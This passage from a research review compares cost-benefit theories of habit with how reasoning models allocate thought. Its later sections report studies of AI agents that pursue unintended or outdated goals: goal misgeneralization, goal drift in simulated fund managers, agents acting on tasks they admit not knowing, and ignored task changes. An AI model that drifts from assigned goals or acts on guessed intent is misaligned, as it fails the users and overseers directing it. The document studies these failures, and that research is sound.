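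They then had ten chances to respond in each version, without seeing the results. Someone who always took the full container into account would respond ten times for the valuable coins and never for the worthless ones, a difference of 10. The average difference was 3.4. It was about 1.3 higher for people who scored one standard deviation above average on a measure of planning during the earlier trials. A measure of model-free learning did not predict the difference. People with a higher fitted planning weight w also responded more to devaluation.

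One weakness of this experiment is that a gold or silver border showed which coins were on offer, so people could avoid the worthless ones without working out where each choice led. The second experiment, with 95 new participants, removed this shortcut. Everyone played a single version, in which one of the two second screens gave gold coins and the other gave silver. For the last 50 training trials, one kind of coin was available 90% of the time and the other only 10%, so most people came to prefer the choice that led to the first kind. Gillan and colleagues then devalued that kind. To respond correctly, people had to use what they knew about where each choice led. Again, planning predicted sensitivity to devaluation and model-free learning did not.

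Participants evidently understood that the full container made the coins worthless. When they could collect coins freely with a mouse in the first experiment, they took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones. Neither this measure nor the number of times they had failed a quiz on the instructions explained the link between planning and sensitivity to devaluation.

The finding connects the two main laboratory measures of planning, but it only partly supports a cost-benefit theory. Both games closely resembled the original two-step task, in which planning earns almost no extra reward. Someone who adjusted planning to its benefit should have planned little during training and then started when a container filled up, so their w would poorly predict their behavior in the later test. The correlation instead suggests that people differ in a stable tendency or ability to plan, which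 affects their behavior in both parts of the experiment.

It also fits poorly with the idea that persistence comes from strong cached values. If it did, people with stronger model-free learning from reward should have persisted more, other things being equal. De Wit and colleagues report that another study found the same pattern with a simple devaluation test. Outcome-insensitive behavior in these tasks seems to reflect weak planning more than strong model-free learning.

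### Changing the stakes at the test

None of the overtraining experiments above varies the stakes at the test while keeping the training and the devalued reward the same. The closest evidence comes from experiments on responses to cues. *Motivational control of habits* (Eder, Mitschke and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Eder and Dignath's experiment with a bad-tasting drink, the cue stopped increasing responses for the drink when people had to drink it immediately after the test, but not when they would drink it later.

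The cost-benefit account in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* can explain why people's sensitivity to devaluation might depend on how soon they will have the devalued drink. Suppressing the response is worthwhile if it avoids an unpleasant drink in a few minutes, but may not be if the drink is further in the future. However, people might simply want a drink less when they are about to taste it.

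Eder and colleagues looked for brain activity that reflected suppression. Their 41 participants learned which symbols and buttons went with which of three fictitious currencies. One currency then lost all its value, and its symbol no longer increased responses for it. The cost-benefit account predicted more activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, where, on this account, the brain weighs the benefit of control against its cost. Instead, activity there decreased when participants saw the symbol for the worthless currency.

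They had registered the prediction and the analysis in advance, so its failure counts more heavily against the account than it would in an exploratory study. They conclude that devaluation did not increase control over the response. The symbol may have stopped prompting the response once the currency lost its value, which would leave nothing to control. But brain activity is only an indirect measure of control, and these responses had not become habits through long practice, so the experiment is better evidence about how people respond to cues than about why an overtrained mouse keeps pressing.

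### Saved effort compared with the other explanations

The value-free account fits both the mice that kept pressing when pressing lost them drinks and the effect of practice on hurried responses. Explaining why long training rarely makes unhurried people insensitive to devaluation requires the further assumption that they can override the habit. The experiments with time limits make that assumption reasonable, but Watson and colleagues caution that there is little direct evidence for the model. A cached value for the old key would also grow with practice and could produce the same hurried errors.

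Rats and people might also give different results because the rats' training makes it easier to form fixed action sequences. In the snack experiments, periods for one button alternated at random with periods for the other. De Wit and colleagues suggest that this mixing may have prevented people from forming the sequences that rats with a single lever can form. Training people on a single button for long, unbroken periods would test this idea, if the devaluation was strong enough that they no longer wanted the reward.

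Planning with knowledge from the wrong context is less likely to explain the behavior of the 2026 mice. They drank their fill of one flavor in their home cages, away from the lever, yet the mice with less training still pressed less for that flavor. Quieting a brain region linked to habits also restored sensitivity in the overtrained mice, which would be surprising if they had been planning with outdated knowledge. In the Amsterdam experiment, people ate the snack in a separate television room and still pressed less for it when they returned to the keys. The wrong-context explanation remains more plausible for rats like Bouton's, which fell ill away from the lever.

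A cost-benefit theory has to explain why the estimate of planning's value is out of date, and learning from experience could be the reason. If chocolate has been worth having on every day of training, the mouse has learned that reconsidering its actions gains nothing. Animals that experienced several changes of value during equally long training should then be less likely to persist, because they would have learned that planning sometimes helps. If persistence is instead a value-free habit, it should depend mainly on how often the animal has pressed.

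An experimenter could also change people's estimate of the value of planning without mentioning the goal. Suppose people first learn, in other tasks, that a green border means careful thought will earn more. The border then appears during a devaluation test, with no reminder of which reward has lost its value. If people had kept working for the devalued reward because they underestimated the benefit of planning, the border should be enough to make them stop. It should have much less effect if they are planning from the wrong context or acting from a strong value-free habit.

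## Whether language models ration their thinking by value

Reasoning models are in some ways easier to study than mice or students, because researchers can count the tokens a model writes before it answers and state exactly what a correct answer is worth. If a model fits the value-of-computation view, it should think longer when more thought is likely to improve its answer, and also when a better answer is worth more. Current models do the first to some extent, but there is little sign so far that they do the second.

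### What sets the length of a model's thinking

Users often set how much a language model thinks. OpenAI's reasoning models accept an effort level from none to max, according to *Exstill* (2026), and Google's Gemini models have a similar setting. Raising the effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, while using about 2.5 times as many output tokens. The provider can also decide. GPT-5 sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on the request's complexity and the tools it needs.

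The same effort label can refer to quite different mechanisms. Sun, Kwon and colleagues explain in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword, while Qwen3's software interrupts the reasoning when it reaches a limit. Such a limit may not affect how long a model thinks. At the medium setting in *ReasonLab* (2026), models used only 7% to 20% of their allowed reasoning tokens.

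Sun and colleagues tested eight recent models on mathematics, science questions and longer agent tasks. The models were GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-5.6-luna, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They found that the effort setting works more like a fixed multiplier on thinking than a budget the model uses only as needed. On software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, raising the effort increased its average cost from $0.27 to $1.24. If the model weighed the benefit of further thinking, it should have stopped early on these tasks at any setting.

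They also had models choose their own effort level after reading the task description, but this gave no consistent advantage over choosing a level at random. It worked better to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if an outside check rejected the answer. On a set of command-line tasks, this rule raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and lowered the cost by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest effort. The rule avoids having to predict the benefit of thinking, but it needs a reliable check, which many real tasks lack.

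### Rewards that charge for tokens

A developer can instead train the model to judge when thinking is worthwhile. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned Russell and Wefald's value of computation into a training reward. If x is the question, y the correct answer and z the reasoning, the reward is

R = log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ log(length of z)

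The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability that the model gives the correct answer. The last term penalizes token use, with γ set to 0.1. Suppose 100 tokens of reasoning raise that probability from 0.2 to 0.8. With natural logarithms, the benefit is 1.39 and the penalty is 0.46, so the reward is 0.93. If the same 100 tokens only raise the probability from 0.90 to 0.95, the benefit is 0.05 and the reward is −0.41.

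De Sabbata and colleagues had a model generate four chains of reasoning for each training question, discarded those that led to a wrong answer, and trained the model on the remaining one with the highest reward. They repeated this several times with Phi-2, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, three small models that are now outdated. On school science, arithmetic, common sense and logic, the trained models generated 36–37% fewer tokens than the same models prompted to reason step by step, and were at least as accurate. They generated 20–27% fewer tokens than models trained with a method that rewards only correct answers.

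The models already wrote less on easy questions before this training, so the reward can't be the only cause. Unlike the value of computation, the reward is calculated after the reasoning, using the correct answer, so the model has to learn from many such scores to predict which questions need thought. The reward also counts every correct answer equally.

Later methods mostly kept that feature. AdaptThink and ThinkLess, both from 2025, train a model to choose between reasoning and answering directly, while a third, ARM, offers a choice of several reasoning formats. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, train both the choice and the length of the reasoning. A correct answer earns a bonus proportional to

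λ = exp(−α T / τ)

where T is the number of tokens used, τ is the number the original model typically used on that problem, and α is 0.9 times the original model's success rate. A correct direct answer earns the full bonus, and a wrong answer earns none. For reasoning of typical length, λ is 0.41 on a problem that the original model always solved and 0.84 on one that it solved a fifth of the time. The model therefore gives up more of its bonus by thinking at length about easy problems.

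Shim and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After training, it solved 56% of the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, at least once in three attempts, up from 46%, and used 28% fewer tokens. It also became more accurate on easier arithmetic problems, but its average token use there rose from 590 to 1,052, so the training did not simply remove unnecessary thought from easy problems.

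In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train only the first token, which determines whether the model reasons. During training, the model attempts each problem equally often with and without reasoning, and learns to favor a mode on problems where that mode does better than it usually does on others. Training takes about 2% of the computation that earlier methods needed.

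These methods use difficulty to judge when thinking helps, but harder problems don't always benefit more from it. If a model will fail however long it thinks, the problem is maximally difficult and thinking has no benefit. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that giving more tokens to the questions a model often gets wrong may not direct them to where longer reasoning improves accuracy. When the experimenters rewarded Qwen3-4B for brevity, its reasoning first became shorter and then longer again, mainly on questions it got wrong.

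### Exams with a shared token budget

A model that answers one question at a time loses little by thinking too long. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions with one token budget for the whole exam, so tokens used on one question were unavailable for the others. The model saw the budget and every question with its point value at the start, and was told to score as many points as possible. It could take the questions in any order, skip some or return to them later.

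Fan and colleagues tested seven models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen at two sizes (7B and 14B), Qwen3 at three (8B, 14B and 32B), and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. They used 50 exams of each length. To measure the effects of position and difficulty, they made every question worth 10 points and controlled for each factor when measuring the other. To measure the effect of value, they gave each question a random value from 1 to 15 points. The table shows rank correlations, averaged over the models.

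| Tokens spent on a question, correlated with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the exam from the top and ran short of tokens for the later questions. The order in which they worked on questions correlated with the printed order (about 0.68) but almost not at all with point value (between −0.03 and −0.09, where negative means they took valuable questions earlier). In the longest exams, DeepSeek-V4 Flash used no tokens on 69% of the questions.

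The models used more tokens on harder questions, but the difference shrank as the exams grew longer. Fan and colleagues conclude that a model works on each question until it finishes, rather than allocating more thought to hard questions in advance. It can work this way only when the exam has few questions.

A good strategy would favor questions that earn many points for few tokens. For example, a question worth 5 points that takes 1,000 tokens is a better choice than one worth 12 points that takes 6,000. To estimate how many tokens each question required, Fan and colleagues had the models solve every question separately with a limit of 40,960 tokens. They then gave the models ten-question exams, with questions listed from easiest to hardest and assigned random point values. The questions that models worked on overlapped with the best choices by 59%, the same as chance, and with the earliest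 questions by 76%. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had got wrong when solving them separately with the larger limit.

Working in order does no harm if the best questions come first, so Fan and colleagues made the easy questions worth the most and printed the hard ones first. The two DeepSeek-V4 models still largely followed the printed order and scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy questions came first. In 20-question exams, all seven models would have done better by dividing the budget equally among the questions.

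Advising the models to plan their use of the budget made the five smaller ones attempt more questions (54% instead of 40% in the longest exams), but it did not make them favor questions worth more points. In a second set of exams, where four of the models predicted the output of short programs, the correlation between the tokens spent on a question and its point value was about 0.02.

The correlation with point value varied by model. In the longest exams, it was between 0.17 and 0.23 for the three Qwen3 models and about zero for both DeepSeek-V4 models. Some models may therefore be slightly sensitive to value, though advice to plan weakened even this slight sensitivity. The token counts are approximate because Fan and colleagues assigned each stretch of reasoning to the question the model had last mentioned.

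People playing the spaceship task, by contrast, planned more when a cue multiplied the points by five. But the models' task was harder. The players saw one trial at a time, each with its own time limit, and could learn from feedback over a hundred or more trials. The models had to compare up to 20 questions at once, estimate how many tokens each would take and keep track of how many they had used, with no practice. The measures also differ, since the human study fits a planning weight and the model study counts tokens.

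A model that lost track of its token budget might run out early even if it was trying to maximize points. Losing track would not explain why it started with the first question instead of the most valuable one, because identifying the most valuable question doesn't require estimating tokens. Still, people also divided limited time badly in the experiments by Oud and colleagues. A fair comparison would give people and models the same exam.

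### Incentives stated in a prompt

A simpler experiment offers the model a reward on a single task. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros and solving small Sudoku puzzles. The models ranged from o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They averaged 68.6% accuracy when promised $0.50 for each correct answer and 68.1% when told there was no payment, a difference easily explained by chance.

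Belotti and colleagues explain this by saying that language models have "no effort margin to adjust", because each query triggers a fixed computational process. This is wrong for reasoning models, which can vary the number of tokens they write even if the computation behind each token may be roughly fixed. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of problems that combine several kinds of thinking, token use rose roughly exponentially with difficulty in essentially every model. These models could in principle also write more when an answer was worth more.

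The experiment gave the models little opportunity to ration their thinking by value. Belotti and colleagues set the reasoning effort to high wherever a model had such a setting, and counted a response as wrong if it exceeded 2,048 tokens, including reasoning. Four of the eight tasks were so easy that the models averaged at least 90% without an incentive. The researchers recorded how many tokens each model used but reported the effect of the bonus only on accuracy. A model could have thought longer for the money without answering more questions correctly, much like the students in Nairobi.

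Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, measured the length of models' answers. They added a sentence to the start of more than 1,300 varied tasks and gave the tasks to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. These are older models that do no separate reasoning before they answer. Telling the models that a task was meaningless, or too difficult for effort to make a difference, led to shorter answers that another language model rated as showing less effort. Threatening them with a loss of money made answers longer. The effect of promising $1,000 varied by model.

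These results also count against the claim that models have no effort to adjust, but they are weak evidence that models weigh costs and benefits. The discouraging sentence included the words "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do less. A longer answer may also contain more padding instead of more thought. And a promised gain worked less reliably than a threatened loss, when the two should have worked about equally well if the models were responding to the value of success.

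A promise of money may also not motivate a model, so Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first measured which outcomes each model preferred. Seven models chose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving members of different animal species or adopting different policies. The rankings from these choices predicted about 94% of further choices. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

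Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was either high or low in that model's own ranking. Judges compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the writing.

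Zhou and Ackerman also checked that the models could do better. When they told a model directly how important it was to perform well, its entry beat the ordinary one 76.8% of the time, with a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models also wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, so they did not ignore the consequences altogether. These results make the lack of an effect from preferred outcomes much more informative than the null result in the study by Belotti and colleagues.

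Most of these entries involved no separate reasoning, but Zhou and Ackerman got the same result when they repeated the essay task with reasoning switched on. They measured the quality of the essays, not the length of the reasoning, so a model might have thought longer without writing a better essay. A model's choice of outcome in a questionnaire may also reveal little about what it will work for. In that case, the experiment shows that the outcome the model said it preferred was not an incentive, and we still don't know how the model would respond to a real one.

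The simplest explanation for all these results is that training rewarded models for adjusting their effort to difficulty and to instructions, but not to the value of an answer. One test would be to train a model on questions with varying point values. Fan and colleagues mention a similar 2026 method, ROI-Reasoning, which trains models to solve or skip questions under a shared token limit but keeps the questions in a fixed order.

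### Giving an agent a separate metareasoning step

Developers can also build software around a model to weigh the benefits of further computation against the resources it uses. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) at Meta describe one such system, the Meta-Reasoning Agent, in *Thinking Before Thinking*. Copies of a model act as workers that attempt a problem or check earlier attempts, while a controller running on the same model decides what they should do next. The controller first summarizes progress and lists possible next steps without information about how much of the budget is left. It then judges which step is worth the computation, given the remaining budget, and either writes instructions for the workers or submits an answer.

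Dahal and colleagues compared the Meta-Reasoning Agent with an agent that has the same workers but chooses each step in a single model call, based on the full history of the run. They tested both with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on mathematical proofs, visual puzzles, long chains of reasoning and the reconstruction of computer programs. Each agent could make up to 100 model calls per problem, or 1,200 for the programs, including the controller's own calls. The Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 3.6 to 4.2 percentage points depending on the benchmark.

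This is the best evidence here that current models can usefully reason about which computations to perform. But deciding whether to think also takes computation, and it improved scores only when there was enough other computation for it to direct. With Opus 4.8 and 400 calls per program, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored 56.6% and the simpler agent 62.7%. With 1,200 calls, the Meta-Reasoning Agent led by 67.2% to 65.3%.

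Part of the Meta-Reasoning Agent's advantage may come from making more calls. When reconstructing programs with GPT-5.5, the simpler agent stopped after about 18% of its 1,200 calls, whereas the Meta-Reasoning Agent used nearly all of its calls with every model. More calls can't be the whole explanation, because the simpler agent with Opus 4.8 roughly doubled its calls as the budget grew and improved by less than three points. But the Meta-Reasoning Agent also works from a shorter summary of its progress and uses its memory differently. Dahal and colleagues did not test these features separately, so their results don't show that the judgment of value alone produced the gain.

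To judge whether more checking is worthwhile, an agent needs some idea of whether its current answer is right. When Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on proofs, the workers' own confidence was higher for a correct proof than for an incorrect one only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The controller's assessment ranked the correct proof higher 88% of the time. The difference was smaller with the other two models.

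Dahal and colleagues gave the Meta-Reasoning Agent one problem at a time and did not vary the value of a solution. Sun and colleagues, who tested some of the newest models in these studies (GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3), did not vary it either. The experiments that did vary the value of success used DeepSeek-V4, GPT-5.4 and other models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. An easy test would be to give the Meta-Reasoning Agent two problems and a single budget, make one problem worth five times as much as the other, and see whether the controller assigns more workers to it.

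## Whether the theory predicts when artificial agents ignore a changed goal

A shopping agent has ordered grey curtains for several rooms at a user's request. The user asks for blue curtains for the next room, but the agent orders grey again. It could have ordered blue, and would have if this had been its first order. On the value-of-computation view, the agent may have relied on an outdated estimate of the benefit of thinking again, as the commuter did at the junction.

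### Four predictions

In a simplified version of the theory's formula, the agent reconsiders its goal when

m q G > k n

q is the agent's estimate of the chance that its instructions or rewards now call for a different action, and G is what it would gain by finding out if they do. The stakes multiplier is m, and reconsidering takes n tokens, each of which subtracts k points. Suppose ordering the wrong color loses 10 points, reconsidering takes 500 tokens, and each token subtracts 0.001 points.

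| Situation | Expected benefit | Cost of thinking | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar order, q = 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Repeat old choice |
| Unfamiliar shop, q = 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | Reconsider |
| Familiar order, tokens at a fifth of the price | 0.2 | 0.1 | Reconsider |
| Familiar order, stakes five times higher | 1.0 | 0.5 | Reconsider |
| Change does not register, q = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Repeat old choice |

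According to the theory, an agent whose goal has changed should fall back on old behavior more often when the situation looks familiar. If it did so just as often in unfamiliar surroundings, that would count against the theory. But a value-free habit would also be stronger in familiar surroundings, so the predicted pattern would fit either explanation.

The theory also predicts that agents will persist in their old behavior more often when the penalty for each reasoning token is higher. If an agent persisted just as often with no penalty, that would be evidence against this prediction, especially if it reasoned for longer and still behaved as before.

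If the theory is right, an agent should persist with its old goal more when the stakes seem low. If it persisted just as much when the stakes were higher, that would count against the theory, but only if the agent responds to stakes in other situations. The models that Fan and colleagues tested hardly responded to stated point values, so they would probably persist just as much at higher stakes, whatever the reason for their persistence.

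Finally, the theory predicts that the agent will keep pursuing the old goal when the change does not trigger its thinking. For example, software might prompt the agent to think only after an error message, and an order for grey curtains produces no error. If the agent persisted just as often when a message announced the change immediately before the order, that would be evidence against the theory.

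The formula also predicts how these factors combine. If q is zero, neither higher stakes nor free tokens should make the agent reconsider. If the agent is certain that its goal has changed, it should reconsider even at fairly low stakes. Stakes and token price should therefore matter most when the agent has weak evidence of a change.

### Game agents that learned the wrong goal

The best-known early examples come from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, where it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points (10 of them), and it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills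 in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

Similar behavior appeared in other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line, and when it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. A third earned points by opening chests, which used up one key each. After training with few keys, it went out of its way to collect more keys than it could use.

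The test levels looked much like the training levels, so these results loosely fit the prediction about familiarity. But the agent can't have been saving effort, because its network does the same amount of calculation at every step. The reward for the coin also never changed. During training, going right and going to the coin earned the same points, so the agent may never have had the coin as its goal.

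Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the part of its network that estimates future reward peaked just before the wall. Its behavior looks more like a trained response than a choice based on a stored value.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the failure much less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went to coins anywhere in the level.

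### Familiar answers to altered problems

Reasoning models are a better test because they can think for longer. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 variants of well-known puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. In one puzzle, the task is to work out how a rabbit population grows if the first pair is permanently infertile. The population doesn't grow, but a reasoning model reinterpreted the infertility as temporary and calculated the Fibonacci sequence.

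Most of the models did worse on the altered puzzles when they reasoned at length. Qwen3-235B solved 65% with thinking off and 38% with it on, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73% to 53%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 66% either way. Failing to notice the alteration doesn't explain the drop for Qwen3-235B, which another language model judged to have understood the altered conditions early in its reasoning 97% of the time with thinking on and 86% with it off.

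Jang and colleagues then cut off the reasoning of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, after a fixed number of tokens and made it answer. The limit had opposite effects on the altered and original versions of problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

| Token limit | Altered problems solved | Original problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 51% | 29% |
| 6,000 | 40% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 57% |
| No added limit | 30% | 73% |

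Allowing the model more thought made it fall back on the familiar solution more often, which goes against a simple reading of the prediction that agents plan more when computation is less scarce. The altered problems may have had shorter solutions, which would explain why a tight limit hurt performance on them less, but not why the model did worse as the limit rose. The differences between neighboring rows are within the margin of error, but the difference between the first and last rows for the altered problems is not.

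A model could reasonably treat an odd condition as a mistake, since users do make typing errors. Jang and colleagues added hints that the problem contained no such errors and that the model should follow it as written. Accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, so distrust of the question explains at most some of the failures. These models are now old, and they carried over a solution learned in training; their goal did not change partway through a task.

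### Agents whose goal changes partway through a task

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. The agents' standing instructions were to pursue profit until the fund met a target, then minimize carbon emissions. The agents had to check for themselves whether the fund had met the target, then switch goals and sell the high-emission stocks.

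All four models drifted more after pursuing profit for longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. In 240 runs, some with 64 steps of pursuing profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested against its final goal, though it failed to sell a few of its old stocks in the hardest conditions. The other models also failed to sell old stocks more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

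The effect of a longer first phase fits the prediction about familiarity, but Arike and colleagues found signs that the agents were simply copying whatever they appeared to have done before. When they replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length, the agents drifted much less, so the amount of text was probably not responsible. When they replaced the agents' earlier responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of such responses. Stored values can't easily explain this increase, because the meaningless strings had never led to any reward, but most of the correlations in this analysis were not statistically significant.

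In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulation with newer models and tested a change that was much harder to notice. After the models had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers edited the original instructions to call for low emissions, without adding any message about the change. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash switched goals immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but Claude usually switched with thinking turned on.

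The Claude result is the best evidence here that too little thinking can make a model miss a changed goal. It doesn't show that Claude had weighed whether thinking was worthwhile, because the experimenters decided whether it could think. Gemini, however, switched to the new goal without thinking. And when the instructions announced the switch in advance and the first phase lasted 32 steps, Claude correctly identified the new goal but did not fully act on it, whether or not it could think.

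Other experiments have varied how obvious a change is, but they changed the means of reaching a goal, not the goal itself. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) describes agents working at the command line after a hidden software change broke a strategy that used to work. Telling the agents about the change recovered a substantial part of the lost performance.

In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents several groups of equivalent tools and silently changed which group worked. While the working group was a previously unused one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not use it on 36% of turns. This fell to zero when Ye told the agent to keep using whatever had worked last and to change groups after a failure. The instruction did not name the working tools, so a general prompt to reconsider was enough. The same instruction hardly helped two less capable models, MiMo-V2.5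 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. All of these agents received a failure message whenever a tool stopped working, but an agent that buys the wrong curtains may not receive one.

### Longer training and a replaced task

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest counterpart to a devaluation test after overtraining. Liu and colleagues trained seven language models on recorded examples of household tasks, science tasks and online shopping in text-based simulations. They then picked a point where the recorded agent had taken a certain action, and replaced the task description with one for which that action was wrong, keeping the history and current scene the same. For example, the task might change from buying a product in blue to buying it in red, while the product page stayed the same. They checked that the new task was still achievable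 and counted how often the model took the old action.

| Model and setting | Before training | After 20 updates | After 800 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, household | 0.6% | 3.5% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 2.6% | 11.1% | 42.9% |
| Ministral-8B, household | 6.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, shopping | 7.4% | 5.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, shopping | 10.0% | 10.3% | 8.6% |

Persistence rose between 20 and 800 updates in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and setting (the exception is in the last row). This comparison is safer than the one with untrained models, because Liu and colleagues counted badly formatted answers as not persisting, and untrained models may give more of them. Reinforcement learning also raised persistence in Qwen3-4B, the only model they tried it on. In the shopping setting, it rose from 10% to 35%.

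The models' persistence resembles that of the overtrained rats, but saving effort is an unlikely cause. The training on recorded examples rewarded the models for reproducing each response, including its reasoning, and did not reward them for thinking less. Liu and colleagues suggest that the scene and history were usually enough to predict the recorded action, so the models learned to rely less on the task description. In support of this, the models' attention to the words of the task fell as training went on. A modified training method that made the models more sensitive to the task reduced persistence and raised Qwen3-8B's average success on new kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%.

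A defender of the theory could say that the shortcut makes learning easier by leaving the model fewer relationships to learn. But that claim is about how training shapes a model, and it doesn't imply that the model will reconsider when an order is more valuable or tokens are less expensive.

Liu and colleagues also tested existing models, including GPT-5.6-Sol at high reasoning effort, by replacing the task with the meaningless text "xxxx". The models could ask the user what to do, but GPT-5.6-Sol took an action in 81% of its responses in the household setting, 37% in the science setting and 95% in the shopping setting. In the household setting, it acted 99.7% of the time when the scene suggested an obvious next step and 29% of the time when it didn't.

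This fits the prediction about familiarity, if an obvious next step counts as familiar. Some of these actions were also harmless, such as opening a cupboard, which many tasks would require. But not asking did matter in another test, where Liu and colleagues gave agents incomplete or contradictory instructions and let them ask for clarification. In the science setting, GPT-5.6-Sol failed 62 tasks that it had completed with full instructions, and it asked no questions in 59 of them. The experimenters did not penalize questions, though asking may have used up one of the agent's limited steps.

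### Thinking at length about the old goal

The theory has the most difficulty explaining agents that think at length and still pursue the old goal. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model had learned from demonstrations that restate the task before every action. When told to put two cellphones in a safe, it restated the new task correctly, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as the agent in the demonstrations had done. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave an even clearer example in the "xxxx" test. In 920 of its 960 shopping actions, it acknowledged that it didn't know what the user wanted, then chose an action that depended on knowing.

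An agent that thinks again may not find out what its goal is now, although the simplified rule assumes that it will. A commuter can plan carefully without recalling the parcel, and the shopping agent could use thousands of tokens comparing grey curtains for a user who wanted blue.

Defenders can reply that this kind of thinking is itself a cached routine. The model learned in training to produce a certain sequence of reasoning for a certain kind of problem, and it runs through that sequence without evaluating which computations are worth doing. Checking the goal is a separate computation, which the model skipped because its estimate of the value of checking was too low. This reply is a reasonable use of the theory, which was always about choosing among computations, not just doing more of them. It also explains why more tokens made Qwen3-32B worse at the altered problems.

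The reply makes the theory untestable if its defenders call reasoning "planning" when it leads to the right action and "cached" when it doesn't. They need to classify the reasoning before they know the outcome. Jang and colleagues' measure of contamination could help. It is the share of paragraphs in a model's reasoning that resemble the solution to the original problem more than the solution to the altered one. Accuracy fell sharply once this share passed about 40%. But the written reasoning may not reveal what determines the action, as the model with the cellphones shows. It would be better to give copies of an agent the same scene with different goals, and check whether their reasoning and actions change with the goal.

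If defenders are right that a model skips checking its goal because checking seems not worth the computation, the model should check more often when the stakes rise or when checking takes less computation. If neither change makes a difference, "cached routine" is just another name for a trained response, and the theory doesn't help explain the behavior.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

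An experimenter could train a reasoning model on one goal in a simulated shop or household, then change the goal. Order values and token prices would have to vary during training and affect the model's reward, so that the model could learn to respond to both. The experimenter would first confirm that the model responds to them when the goal stays the same, and that it can achieve the new goal when starting afresh.

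To test the explanations, which predict different results, the experimenter would vary three things independently after the goal changes: the stakes, the penalty per token and how noticeable the change is. The change might appear only in an edited instruction at the top of a long history, in a brief later note, or in a message just before the action. In a separate condition, the experimenter would hide the instructions and penalize the model for rereading them, to measure goal checking separately from other thinking.

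| Change to the experiment | Saved effort | Strong trained response | Planning for the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes, brief note | More checking, fewer old actions | Perhaps fewer old actions, but no more checking | More thought about the old goal |
| Free tokens, brief note | More checking, fewer old actions | Little change | More thought about the old goal |
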